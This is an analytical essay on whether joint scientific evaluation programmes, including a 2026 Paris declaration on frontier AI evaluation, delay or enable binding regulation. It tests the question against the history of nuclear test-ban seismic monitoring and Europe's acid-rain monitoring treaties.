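# Do shared scientific evaluation programmes for AI delay binding regulation or make it possible?

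## What the question means and how it can be tested

In a shared scientific evaluation programme, several governments pool money, methods or data to measure or assess a common problem. Governments have set up such programmes for nuclear tests, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate, often while they still disagreed about what anyone should be required to do. They are now setting them up for artificial intelligence. People disagree about whether these programmes help prepare binding rules or give governments a respectable way to delay them.

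One recent agreement fits both readings. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Such evaluation can include pre-deployment testing, in which someone other than the developer examines a model before its release. But the signatories set no penalties and, as Stanciuc pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), no shared limits on risk.

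On a hopeful reading, this is a first step. The signatories agreed on the need for a predictable regulatory framework, and its drafters could use common measurements. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, says he has nothing against the content, but that non-binding statements do not replace regulation and voluntary standards have already failed in this industry. Before the Paris meeting, the French AI safety group CeSIA had argued in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* for common red lines with international verification, because it expected voluntary principles to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored.

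### Rules, timing and stringency

A binding rule is a duty in a treaty or statute whose breach has legal consequences. Declarations and voluntary accords are not binding rules, whoever signs them.

A programme could affect a binding rule's timing or its stringency, which is how much more the rule demands of the parties than they would have done without the rule. The programme has a deferral effect if it makes the rule come later or weakens it, and an enabling effect if it makes the rule come sooner or stricter. Both can happen in the same case. For example, governments might delay a first treaty for five years while the programme collects data, then agree on a stricter one than they would have signed at the start.

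Stringency is the harder of the two to measure. The definition comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which calls it "depth of cooperation". For a pollution treaty, depth is the gap between the level of pollution the treaty allows and the level that would have existed without it. Nobody can observe the second level, so the paper suggests using either the level at the time of signing or a projection of the trend before signing, though it calls both substitutes crude.

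The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant a year, its emissions have been falling by 3 units a year, and it signs a treaty that commits it to reaching 70 units in ten years. The treaty requires a cut of 30 units from the level at signing, but no cut beyond the existing trend, which would bring emissions to 70 units anyway if it continued.

Many environmental treaties separate measurement from limits. Koivurova and Pölönen describe how states first conclude a framework convention with general obligations and later add protocols, which are separate treaties containing specific limits. According to Susskind's *Environmental Diplomacy*, the parties to a typical convention promise to take "all appropriate measures", agree to cooperate in research and share information, and create a secretariat and a regular conference. A country can sign without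 accepting any particular cut. The Barcelona Convention on the Mediterranean, for example, established procedures for monitoring sources of pollution but required no reductions.

A framework convention therefore often provides the legal basis for a shared evaluation programme, and any limits appear in its protocols, as they often do. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, observes that parties to environmental treaties frequently tighten their obligations as knowledge of the problem grows and ways of dealing with it emerge. But this tightening is seldom automatic. Under a typical convention, delegates meet every few years, review the new science and decide afresh whether to propose anything. The alternative is a trigger, a provision fixed in advance that specifies which finding requires which action.

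### How a programme could delay rules

The most familiar way a shared programme could delay regulation is by giving governments a reason to wait for its results. Susskind notes that a country which wants to postpone costly pollution controls can easily argue for further study before anyone makes a long-term commitment, and find experts to doubt the evidence that others put forward. A joint programme strengthens that argument because all the governments in it have already conceded that they need to know more. The IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, anticipated this argument in its first assessment report, where it suggested that the preamble to a possible climate convention mention the need to respond "without awaiting absolute scientific certainty".

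Governments can have good reason to delay regulation, because acting early risks a needless or mistaken rule. But waiting for clear evidence risks acting too late, and participants in the AI debate call this problem the evidence dilemma. Delay does more harm when the damage cannot be undone. The convention on trade in endangered species took ten years from the first call for action to signature, and Susskind points out that many animal and plant species were destroyed in that time.

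Research funding can also be a political substitute for a rule. A minister under pressure to respond can ease that pressure by announcing a research programme within weeks, at a small fraction of the cost of emission cuts or a ban. This counts as deferral only if the pressure would otherwise have produced a rule, which is difficult to establish afterwards.

The standard of proof may also rise with each report. Opponents of a rule can ask first whether the harm exists, then how large it is, then who causes it, and then whether a given cut would reduce it by enough to justify the expense. These are fair questions, but opponents can keep raising them after every report unless there is prior agreement, such as a trigger, on what evidence would be sufficient.

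Finally, the parties being evaluated often control evaluators' access. Almost every agreement in Susskind's survey relied on self-reporting by countries, and he argues that the most powerful states can control the spread of technical information. In AI, the developer holds the model. The developers who signed in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves them considerable discretion. Anyone who can withhold access can slow a programme down, and can also bargain by offering to cooperate only while cooperation remains voluntary.

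A programme might weaken a rule as well as delay it. Measurement works best with as many countries as possible, but a rule that has to satisfy all of them tends to require only what the least willing will accept. Susskind's example is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which requires disposal in an "environmentally sound manner" and leaves each country to decide what that means. African states that wanted stricter rules had to negotiate their own regional agreement.

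### How a programme could lead to rules

Negotiators need an agreed baseline. A duty to cut something by a third means little until the parties agree on the starting figure. Ivers, in an article for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, divides environmental treaty-making into stages and puts fact-finding, when governments build consensus on the nature of the problem, before bargaining over a convention. Shared data also leave less to argue about, since a government that helped produce the numbers will find it awkward to reject them later.

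Measurement can show where cross-border harm comes from. A country with dying lakes cannot demand much of its neighbours while each of them can blame the others. Joint monitoring, like that organised by European states for acid rain, lets scientists estimate how much of the pollution falling on one country came from another. The victims then know whom to negotiate with. Some polluters may also discover how much of their pollution lands at home, which gives them their own reason to want a rule.

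The same instruments can later be used to check compliance, but scholars disagree about how much measurement can do by itself. Downs and colleagues use the term "managerial school" for a group, prominently including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, that holds that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement. This school sees transparency as a large part of the remedy for the breaches that do occur, because a state that expects to be caught gains less from cheating.

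Downs and colleagues reply that this holds for undemanding treaties. They model two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the other side has to threaten longer retaliation. With the numbers they chose, a threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The percentages depend on the assumptions, but the link between deeper cuts and longer retaliation matters for any evaluation programme. A state cannot retaliate against a breach that it cannot detect, so strict rules require monitoring, but monitoring does not make states willing to punish breaches.

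Trust among officials is the least tangible of the mechanisms. According to *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, a paper on climate diplomacy, few international regimes start fully formed, and most become broader and deeper as the parties gain confidence in one another and in the regime. Years of joint technical work can build this confidence, and they also leave behind an organisation that a later agreement can use. During the negotiations that followed the UN climate convention, a paper from the UNFCCC secretariat suggested that a new protocol could use the convention's existing secretariat, subsidiary bodies and review process.

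Susskind supplies much of the argument that this approach delays binding regulation, but he also describes how it can succeed. Campaigners cite a signed convention as proof that their government owes further action, and in some cases the evidence that accumulates under the convention is enough to "melt political resistance". He thinks both delay and success occur. Dates alone cannot show which occurred in a given case, because they don't show what caused the outcome.

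### Why the order of events proves little

Almost any rule on a technical subject comes after some measurement of it. If there is a programme in one decade and a treaty in the next, that order alone does not show whether the programme produced the treaty, delayed it or made no difference. Deciding between these requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what the same governments would have done without the programme.

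Rising concern can lead to both an evaluation programme and a binding rule. After an alarming discovery, governments can fund research almost at once, while legislation takes years, so the programme comes first even if the rule would have been adopted without it. Susskind mentions that domestic opposition to a protocol has sometimes weakened simply with time, which would look like the effect of accumulating evidence. A comparison that ignores these possibilities will overestimate how much programmes contribute to regulation.

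Selection can also bias the comparison the other way, making a programme appear to cause delay that was really due to opposition to regulation. Governments that oppose a rule may agree to a programme because it is the most they will accept. Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, reports that polluting states staunchly opposed targets for sulphur dioxide, and that the loose framework convention was the compromise that kept them in. In such cases, the opposition may have caused both the programme and the years without limits that followed. Without the programme, there might have been no convention and no limits either.

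A good compliance record is not enough to show that a scientific programme led to effective regulation. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district without cuts. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating promises that they expect to break. If every party meets a limit that followed a scientific programme, the programme may have led them to an effective rule, or they may have picked a limit that they were going to meet anyway.

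### Four questions for each case

In any historical case, we cannot observe what would have happened without the programme. Researchers can still use the historical record to answer narrower questions, and the answers make some explanations much less likely than others.

1. Did rule-making wait for the programme? A gap of ten years is not enough to show this. The evidence to look for is a government or legislature that had a proposal in hand and postponed it with the pending results as the reason, or a law that tied a decision to the delivery of a report. If nobody had proposed a rule, nothing was waiting.

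2. Did the findings enter the rule? Limits, baselines, lists of substances and methods of calculation leave traces in a legal text, and one can often follow them back to particular data. A round number that negotiators settled on for political convenience is a sign that the science did less. The programme may still have helped by raising concern or building trust, but that is harder to show.

3. Did the rule go beyond what states would have done anyway? This is the test of stringency, and it calls for both of the baselines that Downs and colleagues propose, the level at signing and the earlier trend. It also helps to look at states that stayed outside the rule. If their conduct changed as much as that of the parties, the rule probably added little.

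4. What else changed at the time? A new government, an accident, a cheaper technology or an economic collapse can each bring a rule forward or make it easy to meet. Byrne notes that some scholars credit de-industrialisation and unrelated energy policy with most of the sulphur cuts that Europe's first protocol required.

The answers have to be read together. If governments waited for results and then wrote a rule that made no use of them, the case that the programme delayed regulation is strong. If they waited and the findings then shaped a rule much stricter than the existing trend, the programme probably delayed regulation but made it stricter, and whether that was worthwhile depends on how much damage occurred in the meantime. If no rule has followed, there is nothing to check for use of the findings or to compare with the trend. A long wait then counts against the programme only if some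 government was otherwise ready to legislate.

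## Seismic monitoring and the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1996

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing a public issue. In 1954, fallout from an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making others seriously ill. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, apparently all favoured an end to testing. But according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Americans wanted a working control system before any political agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first.

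In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to detect violations of a test ban. He called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first dismissed the talks as an attempt to delay an end to testing, and argued that technical experts could not solve a political problem. He agreed to them in May. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the Soviet government saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the US government saw them as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

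### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article the CIA later released, describes a single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada facing separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The experts had little trouble with explosions in the air, which give off sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, or in the ocean, which send sound through the water. But a deeply buried explosion traps its debris, so distant observers have only the shaking of the ground to go by.

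The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and held that existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet side found that unacceptable. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He believed this network would identify 90 per cent of events of at least five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and the American experts at 100.

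Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's proposal but left open who would decide on inspections. The next day Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations, which began on 31 October. The three powers soon suspended their tests, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Up to this point, the joint study had brought a treaty closer. Richards and Zavales report that the US government felt that the outcome compelled it to show its commitment to ending tests, and critics such as the physicist Edward Teller complained of a Soviet propaganda victory.

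### Explosions that look like earthquakes

The experts had based their estimate for underground tests on a single nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. They also had only one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should first drop at some stations. Analysts therefore had to see which way the ground moved first, but background noise often hides that movement when the signal is weak. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so each reduction in the threshold adds many more events to sort.

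In October 1958, just before the negotiations opened, the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada as part of Operation Hardtack II. The following January, its negotiators told the Soviet side that the new recordings undermined the experts' finding. The stations nearest to Rainier had given unusually large readings, so seismologists had overestimated its signal. If an explosion of a given yield produced a weaker signal, analysts would have to distinguish it from smaller earthquakes, which are more numerous. The Americans now estimated that Penney's network would be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, whereas the experts had estimated 20 to 100.

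There was a good scientific case for reopening the finding. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, explained that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. In the department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, a panel under Lloyd Berkner suggested a possible remedy, with about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions.

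A second American argument was harder to answer with more instruments. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling, could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Berkner's panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

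Experts from both sides met again in November and December 1959, and this time, Barth found, every scientist's position matched his nationality. They mainly disputed how to convert a bomb's yield, Y, in kilotons, into seismic magnitude, M. The Americans fitted the data with M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet side left out readings it considered unreliable, recalculated others, and arrived at M = 4.2 + 2/3 log Y. For a one-kiloton explosion, the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. The difference mattered greatly for monitoring, because the Americans counted 25,000 earthquakes a year above the size of such an explosion, while the Soviet experts counted 3,000. The data were uncertain enough to support both interpretations, and Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had instructions to emphasise disagreement.

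### The 1963 treaty

Diplomats tried to bargain over the uncertainty. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March but rejected the inspection quota and wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. By early 1961 it was offering three inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten, while Khrushchev would accept two or three. They never agreed on a number, and in the summer of 1963 they settled on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

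Richards and Zavales conclude that the perceived weakness of seismology did much to prevent a comprehensive ban, but there were other obstacles. Soviet leaders regarded inspections as a cover for espionage. A comprehensive treaty seemed unlikely to win the necessary two-thirds of the US Senate even if the two sides agreed on how many inspections to allow. The US military supported the limited treaty of 1963 on condition that an extensive underground testing programme continued. Governments also demanded verification selectively. A US panel had concluded in 1962 that tests in outer space would be difficult to detect, yet the 1963 treaty banned them and contained no verification provisions.

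The technical doubts also turned out to be exaggerated. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the true number was clearly about zero. Seismologists had found a better way to tell the two apart, but too late for the negotiations. Earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions do, even when the waves through its interior are equally strong. One comparison published in 1963 found that most earthquakes generated surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from explosions of similar size. Decoupling proved difficult too. An American project to test it budgeted $3.2 million for a cavity to hold a 100-ton explosion, but by 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun to build the cavity.

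Richards and Zavales write that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. They estimate that the 1958 network, which nobody built, would have done about ten times better. The main improvements came from national research and from observing the underground tests that the treaty allowed. The US Defense Department had funded this research by increasing government spending on seismology more than thirtyfold.

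### The Group of Scientific Experts

Governments resumed joint work in the 1970s. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the idea of a permanent expert group to two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman. After a meeting in 1973, they concluded that occasional expert meetings would achieve nothing, and they wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), with members from both Cold War blocs and from non-aligned countries such as India and Egypt.

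The Group of Scientific Experts had a narrower job than the experts of 1958. Its mandate was to specify a global network of seismic stations, the means of exchanging their data, and the centres that would process the data. In its third report, in 1984, the Group said the purpose was to help verify a comprehensive test ban treaty, although no such treaty existed. It did not have to decide how much uncertainty a government should accept. Richards and Zavales see the confusion of technical and political questions as a recurring problem in test-ban debates, because experts can estimate what a network will miss but have no special authority to say whether that is acceptable.

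The Group ran three large tests, mostly with signals from natural earthquakes:

- The 1984 test tried out the exchange of basic measurements, such as the time at which a wave arrived and its strength. According to *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, 37 countries sent reports over the telecommunications system of the World Meteorological Organization. Centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm analysed them and sent back lists of located events. It was a trial of communications more than of seismology, and the technology of the time limited it to these summaries.

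- The 1991 test added the recorded waveforms themselves, which contain far more information and let analysts at a centre examine a signal directly. Ringdal (1991), in *Regional detection performance during GSETT-2*, reports that 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 consecutive days, and that national centres passed them to four experimental international centres. The data set held by IRIS, a seismology consortium, covers 3,000 seismic events from the test.

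- The third test, which began in January 1995, replaced the four centres with a single prototype in Arlington, Virginia. It was the closest to a working system, and more than 50 countries eventually took part. After its first year, Ringdal (1996) reported that the test had validated a design with one data centre, about 50 primary stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones. The system had to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system.

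By then, negotiators in Geneva were drafting the treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts had decided on the third test in 1993, and Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug (1996), in *Norway's NDC*, say that giving the negotiators timely technical information was as important an objective as trying out the design. The final treaty provided for 50 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send data on request. The Group also adjusted the test to fit the treaty network. According to its 1996 final report, it removed some stations that would not belong to that network and encouraged countries with planned treaty stations to join the test. The prototype centre kept running until 2000, and its software went to the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna.

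### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. The negotiating conference required consensus and failed to reach it in August 1996, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. By 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

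The treaty is still not in force because 44 specific countries with nuclear weapons or the potential to make them must all ratify it first, and nine ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. Russia, the ninth, revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Any one of the 44 can therefore keep the treaty from taking effect, however good the monitoring is.

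The monitoring system operates even though the treaty is not in force. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that more than 90 per cent of the system's 337 planned facilities were ready. In the interview, Chernenko's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, he also described an exercise in Namibia where about 250 experts were rehearsing an on-site inspection. Real inspections, over which the 1963 talks failed, can start only once the treaty is in force.

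### Did monitoring delay the ban or prepare it?

The wait for technical findings delayed rule-making between 1958 and 1963. Eisenhower made expert agreement a condition of political talks, and the Soviet Union proposed a draft comprehensive treaty within weeks of the talks opening. Western negotiators rejected it partly because they lacked confidence in the proposed monitoring network. However, the doubts that delayed the talks came mainly from American research outside the joint programme. A shared network might have resolved them sooner. The two sides never built one, so they spent 1959 arguing over recordings one side had made with its own instruments.

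Missing science is a poor explanation for why a comprehensive ban took more than 25 years after monitoring had reached the standard that Washington set in 1963. In the three decades after the early negotiations, the nuclear powers carried out over 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. They used these tests to develop weapons, which gave them a reason to oppose a ban however good seismometers became. There is also little sign that the Group of Scientific Experts delayed the ban, since its first two monitoring tests took place before the final negotiations and its third ran alongside them.

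Opponents of test limits could still make use of doubts about verification. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes that treaty as stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Differences in geology between test sites could have been enough to feed such suspicions. Richards and Zavales give later formulas for both sides' main test sites, which imply that a permitted 150-kiloton explosion at the Soviet site would register at about magnitude 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would estimate roughly 470 kilotons, three times the limit. In 1999 the Senate rejected the comprehensive treaty, and Woo and Hoell, in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*, regard verification concerns as a key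 reason, although the monitoring system was already being built.

The findings did shape the 1996 treaty, whose seismic network follows the design the Group had tested, including the division between primary and auxiliary stations. They influenced the 1963 treaty mostly by limiting its scope, since negotiators left out tests underground, the one environment where the experts' agreement had broken down.

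Stringency is harder to judge. The 1963 treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original parties, while France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. This suggests that the treaty changed behaviour, though the parties gave up less than it seems because they could move their tests underground. Testing had already begun to stop before the 1996 treaty. The Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk closed in 1991, and the United States last tested in 1992. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports over 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea. States that wanted to test may have refused to sign. The halt is also less secure than it appears from these numbers, since both the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

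Political events explain the timing of both treaties better than advances in monitoring do. The Cuban missile crisis pushed the superpowers towards the first treaty, as did a worldwide rise in fallout and a change in American strategy that reduced the need for very large warheads. The second came after the Cold War ended. The Group's work probably mattered more to the speed of the later negotiations, which produced a complete text, including a verification system, between January 1994 and August 1996. Those negotiators could draw on almost two decades of joint design and testing, while the diplomats of 1958 had started with only a proposed network and data from one explosion.

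## Europe's joint acid-rain monitoring and its treaties, from 1972

European governments built a network to monitor acid rain before they negotiated limits on pollution, whereas the nuclear powers spent years arguing over a seismic network that nobody had built. The Europeans later agreed by treaty to share their network's cost, and they used its results in the negotiations. Acid rain begins when power stations, factories and vehicles burn coal and oil. The sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides they release turn into acids in the air and fall with rain, snow and dust, often in another country.

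In the 1960s, scientists connected sulphur emissions in continental Europe with the acidification of Scandinavian lakes (UNECE, *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*, 2015). Several countries remained sceptical (Isaksen, *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, 2018). They had an interest in doubting the link, since accepting it would expose them to demands for expensive cuts that mainly helped their neighbours.

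In 1972 the OECD, an organisation of mostly Western industrial countries, began a joint study in which eleven of its European members measured sulphur in air and rain. By 1977 this and other studies had confirmed that pollutants could travel several thousand kilometres before doing damage. Specialists, at least, had therefore settled the broad scientific question two years before governments signed a treaty and eight years before any government accepted a binding limit.

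The OECD study left out the communist countries, although their sulphur crossed borders too. In 1975 both Cold War blocs signed the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which called for an extensive international monitoring programme, starting with sulphur dioxide. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which had members in both blocs, then set up EMEP, a joint programme to measure air pollution and estimate how it travels across Europe.

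EMEP was already running when 32 governments and the European Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in November 1979. The parties promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible". They were more specific about measurement, and one article listed what EMEP needed, including comparable methods, regular exchange of emissions data and periodic review of the models. It also kept the monitoring stations under national control.

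The convention defines long-range pollution as pollution from so far away that it is generally impossible to tell which individual sources contributed to it. According to a footnote, the convention contains no rule on liability for damage. EMEP could estimate each country's share of the acid but could not trace it to a particular chimney.

### Forest damage and the 30% Club

West Germany and Britain were among the main opponents of sulphur limits in 1979, but the West German government changed sides in 1982. By then, German researchers had reported widespread damage to the country's forests, newspapers were writing about *Waldsterben* (forest death), and the new Green party was gaining votes. The government announced its support for emission cuts at a conference in Stockholm that June, and the following year it imposed strict limits on large power plants at home.

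The reversal is hard to credit to the shared programme. The German government had kept its position for years despite evidence that German sulphur harmed Scandinavian lakes, but changed it quickly in response to evidence of damage to German forests. Much of the forest evidence came from national research, and some early predictions of forest collapse proved too gloomy. The earlier joint studies probably mattered because they had established that sulphur crosses borders, which gave a government worried about its own trees a reason to want cuts abroad as well.

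West Germany soon acted on that reason by hosting a conference in Munich in June 1984, which asked the convention's governing body to adopt a specific agreement on sulphur "as a matter of highest priority". Sweden and other impatient governments had already formed a group later known as the 30% Club, whose members declared in 1984 that they would cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Byrne credits the club with shaming uncooperative states and strongly influencing the treaty that followed.

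The political scientist Marc Levy's 1993 study of the regime centres on this kind of comparison, which he called "tote-board diplomacy", after the racecourse boards that show how the betting stands. Governments announced targets and reported emissions in front of one another, so campaigners and foreign ministers could see who was behind. *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007) lists Levy among the researchers who found that the first sulphur protocol reduced emissions further than would have been expected without it. It also reports a later criticism of several of these studies, that countries chose whether to ratify, so those that did may already have been planning cuts.

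Public comparison did not always work. In 1988 twelve states declared that they would cut nitrogen oxides by 30 per cent, but Byrne reports that only three had done so by 1998. He suggests that Scandinavian governments had used the sulphur declaration to push for a binding treaty, while the nitrogen declaration owed much to pressure from non-governmental organisations and its signatories had less incentive to comply.

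### A duty to pay for monitoring

In its early years, EMEP relied on voluntary payments from governments and on the UN Environment Programme, whose contribution was due to stop at the end of 1984. Together these did not cover its work, and the convention made no provision for financing it. On 28 September 1984 the parties therefore signed a protocol that made contributions to EMEP mandatory. It was the first protocol under the convention, and the first binding limit on emissions came nine months later.

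The order of the two protocols is less significant than it looks. When the convention's governing body first met, in June 1983, it recommended elements for a funding agreement and recognised the need to cut sulphur emissions from 1980 levels by 1993 to 1995. Work on funding and emission limits therefore ran in parallel, and nothing in the treaty texts made the sulphur limit conditional on EMEP's funding. The funding protocol also took effect in January 1988, four months after the sulphur protocol. It needed ratification by 19 states in EMEP's area, whose combined share of the UN budget had to exceed 40 per cent, while the sulphur protocol needed only 16 ratifications.

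Every party within EMEP's geographical area must pay a yearly share of the cost of EMEP's international centres, in proportion to what it pays into the regular UN budget. Under the 2015 scale, Germany (16.9 per cent), France (13.2), Britain (12.2) and Italy (10.5) together paid more than half the cost. Russia paid 5.8 per cent, Norway 2.0 and Montenegro about 0.01. Canada and the United States lie outside the area and pay voluntarily. The protocol allows payment in kind and originally mentioned payment in non-convertible currency, which made it easier for communist countries to take part.

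The scale of contributions ignores how much each country pollutes and how much acid falls on it. This kept the dispute over payment separate from the dispute over responsibility. The parties must consider changing the shares every six years, or sooner if the budget grows two and a half times or they add a centre, but any change requires consensus. A party may withdraw once the protocol has been in force for it for five years, and owes its contributions until the withdrawal takes effect.

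The shared budget pays for the centres, while governments run their own measuring stations. InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, counts more than 200 stations in 40 countries. Weather varies so much between years that a fall in acid deposition after one wet or windy year is weak evidence that emissions fell. *A chronology of global air quality* describes how the programme was therefore designed to measure many substances over long periods.

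### How EMEP checks the data

EMEP began with three centres. The Chemical Coordinating Centre in Norway organises the measurements, and two meteorological centres, one in Norway and one in Russia, run the models. After 1999, EMEP added a centre for integrated assessment, which combines the science with the costs of control. EMEP now also has a centre that collects emission inventories and projections.

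To estimate how much pollution crosses borders, modellers start with governments' reports of how much sulphur and nitrogen their countries emit and where. They divide Europe into a grid, add weather data, and follow parcels of air as they pick up pollutants, which react chemically and fall to the ground. They then compare the results with concentrations that the stations have measured in air and rain. *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* (di Primio, 1996) found that the models' annual averages were increasingly in reasonable agreement with observations.

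These comparisons put some pressure on governments to report accurately. If a government reported a steep fall in emissions but stations downwind measured no decline, analysts would have reason to question the inventory. The staff also look for breaks in each country's series of reported emissions and promote a common method for calculating emissions. The Chemical Coordinating Centre examines the raw station data, and analysts discarded part of the record when studying long-term trends. Di Primio credits this work with steadily improving the completeness and reliability of national data.

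Di Primio nevertheless concluded that the system was not enough to verify compliance. Verification would require an independent international body with its own means of monitoring, but EMEP's centres are national laboratories with an international role, and they rely heavily on data from governments. A common method makes inventories easier to compare, but a government could apply it to false figures. Without continuous measurement at every source, he saw no way to be certain that the reported data were true.

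The parties still accepted EMEP's estimates as a basis for discussing cuts. In the test-ban talks of 1959, by contrast, every scientist's position matched his nationality. Governments had agreed in the convention to make EMEP's models available and review them periodically, and few of the questions touched on national security. Errors also had smaller consequences, since a mistaken estimate could make a country pay an unfair share, whereas an error in monitoring a test ban could leave a nuclear test undetected.

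### The first limits, 1985 and 1988

The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 required each party to cut its sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. The figure came from the 30% Club, and no one had calculated that it would protect a particular lake or forest. EMEP's findings had helped show that cuts were necessary but did little to determine how large they should be.

The protocol did use the programme to calculate "transboundary fluxes", the pollution that a party sends across its borders. A party could cut either these fluxes or its total emissions. Fluxes can't be calculated from a power station's fuel bills and have to be modelled. The protocol instructed EMEP to supply the governing body with these calculations every year.

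The 30 per cent cut was probably less demanding than it appears. According to the protocol's preamble, a number of parties had already decided to make such a cut, and the 1980 baseline gave parties credit for any reductions in the five years before they signed. Britain, Poland, Spain and the United States, which was then running a large research programme of its own, stayed out. A smaller group could therefore adopt a firm target without waiting for the most reluctant governments, but this left some major polluters without a limit.

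The Sofia Protocol of 1988 set a weaker requirement for nitrogen oxides, which come from vehicles as well as power stations. By the end of 1994, each party's emissions could be no higher than in 1987, or than in an earlier year that it could choose under certain conditions. Parties also had to apply emission standards to new vehicles and large new plants, and to provide enough unleaded petrol for cars with catalytic converters, which leaded petrol damages.

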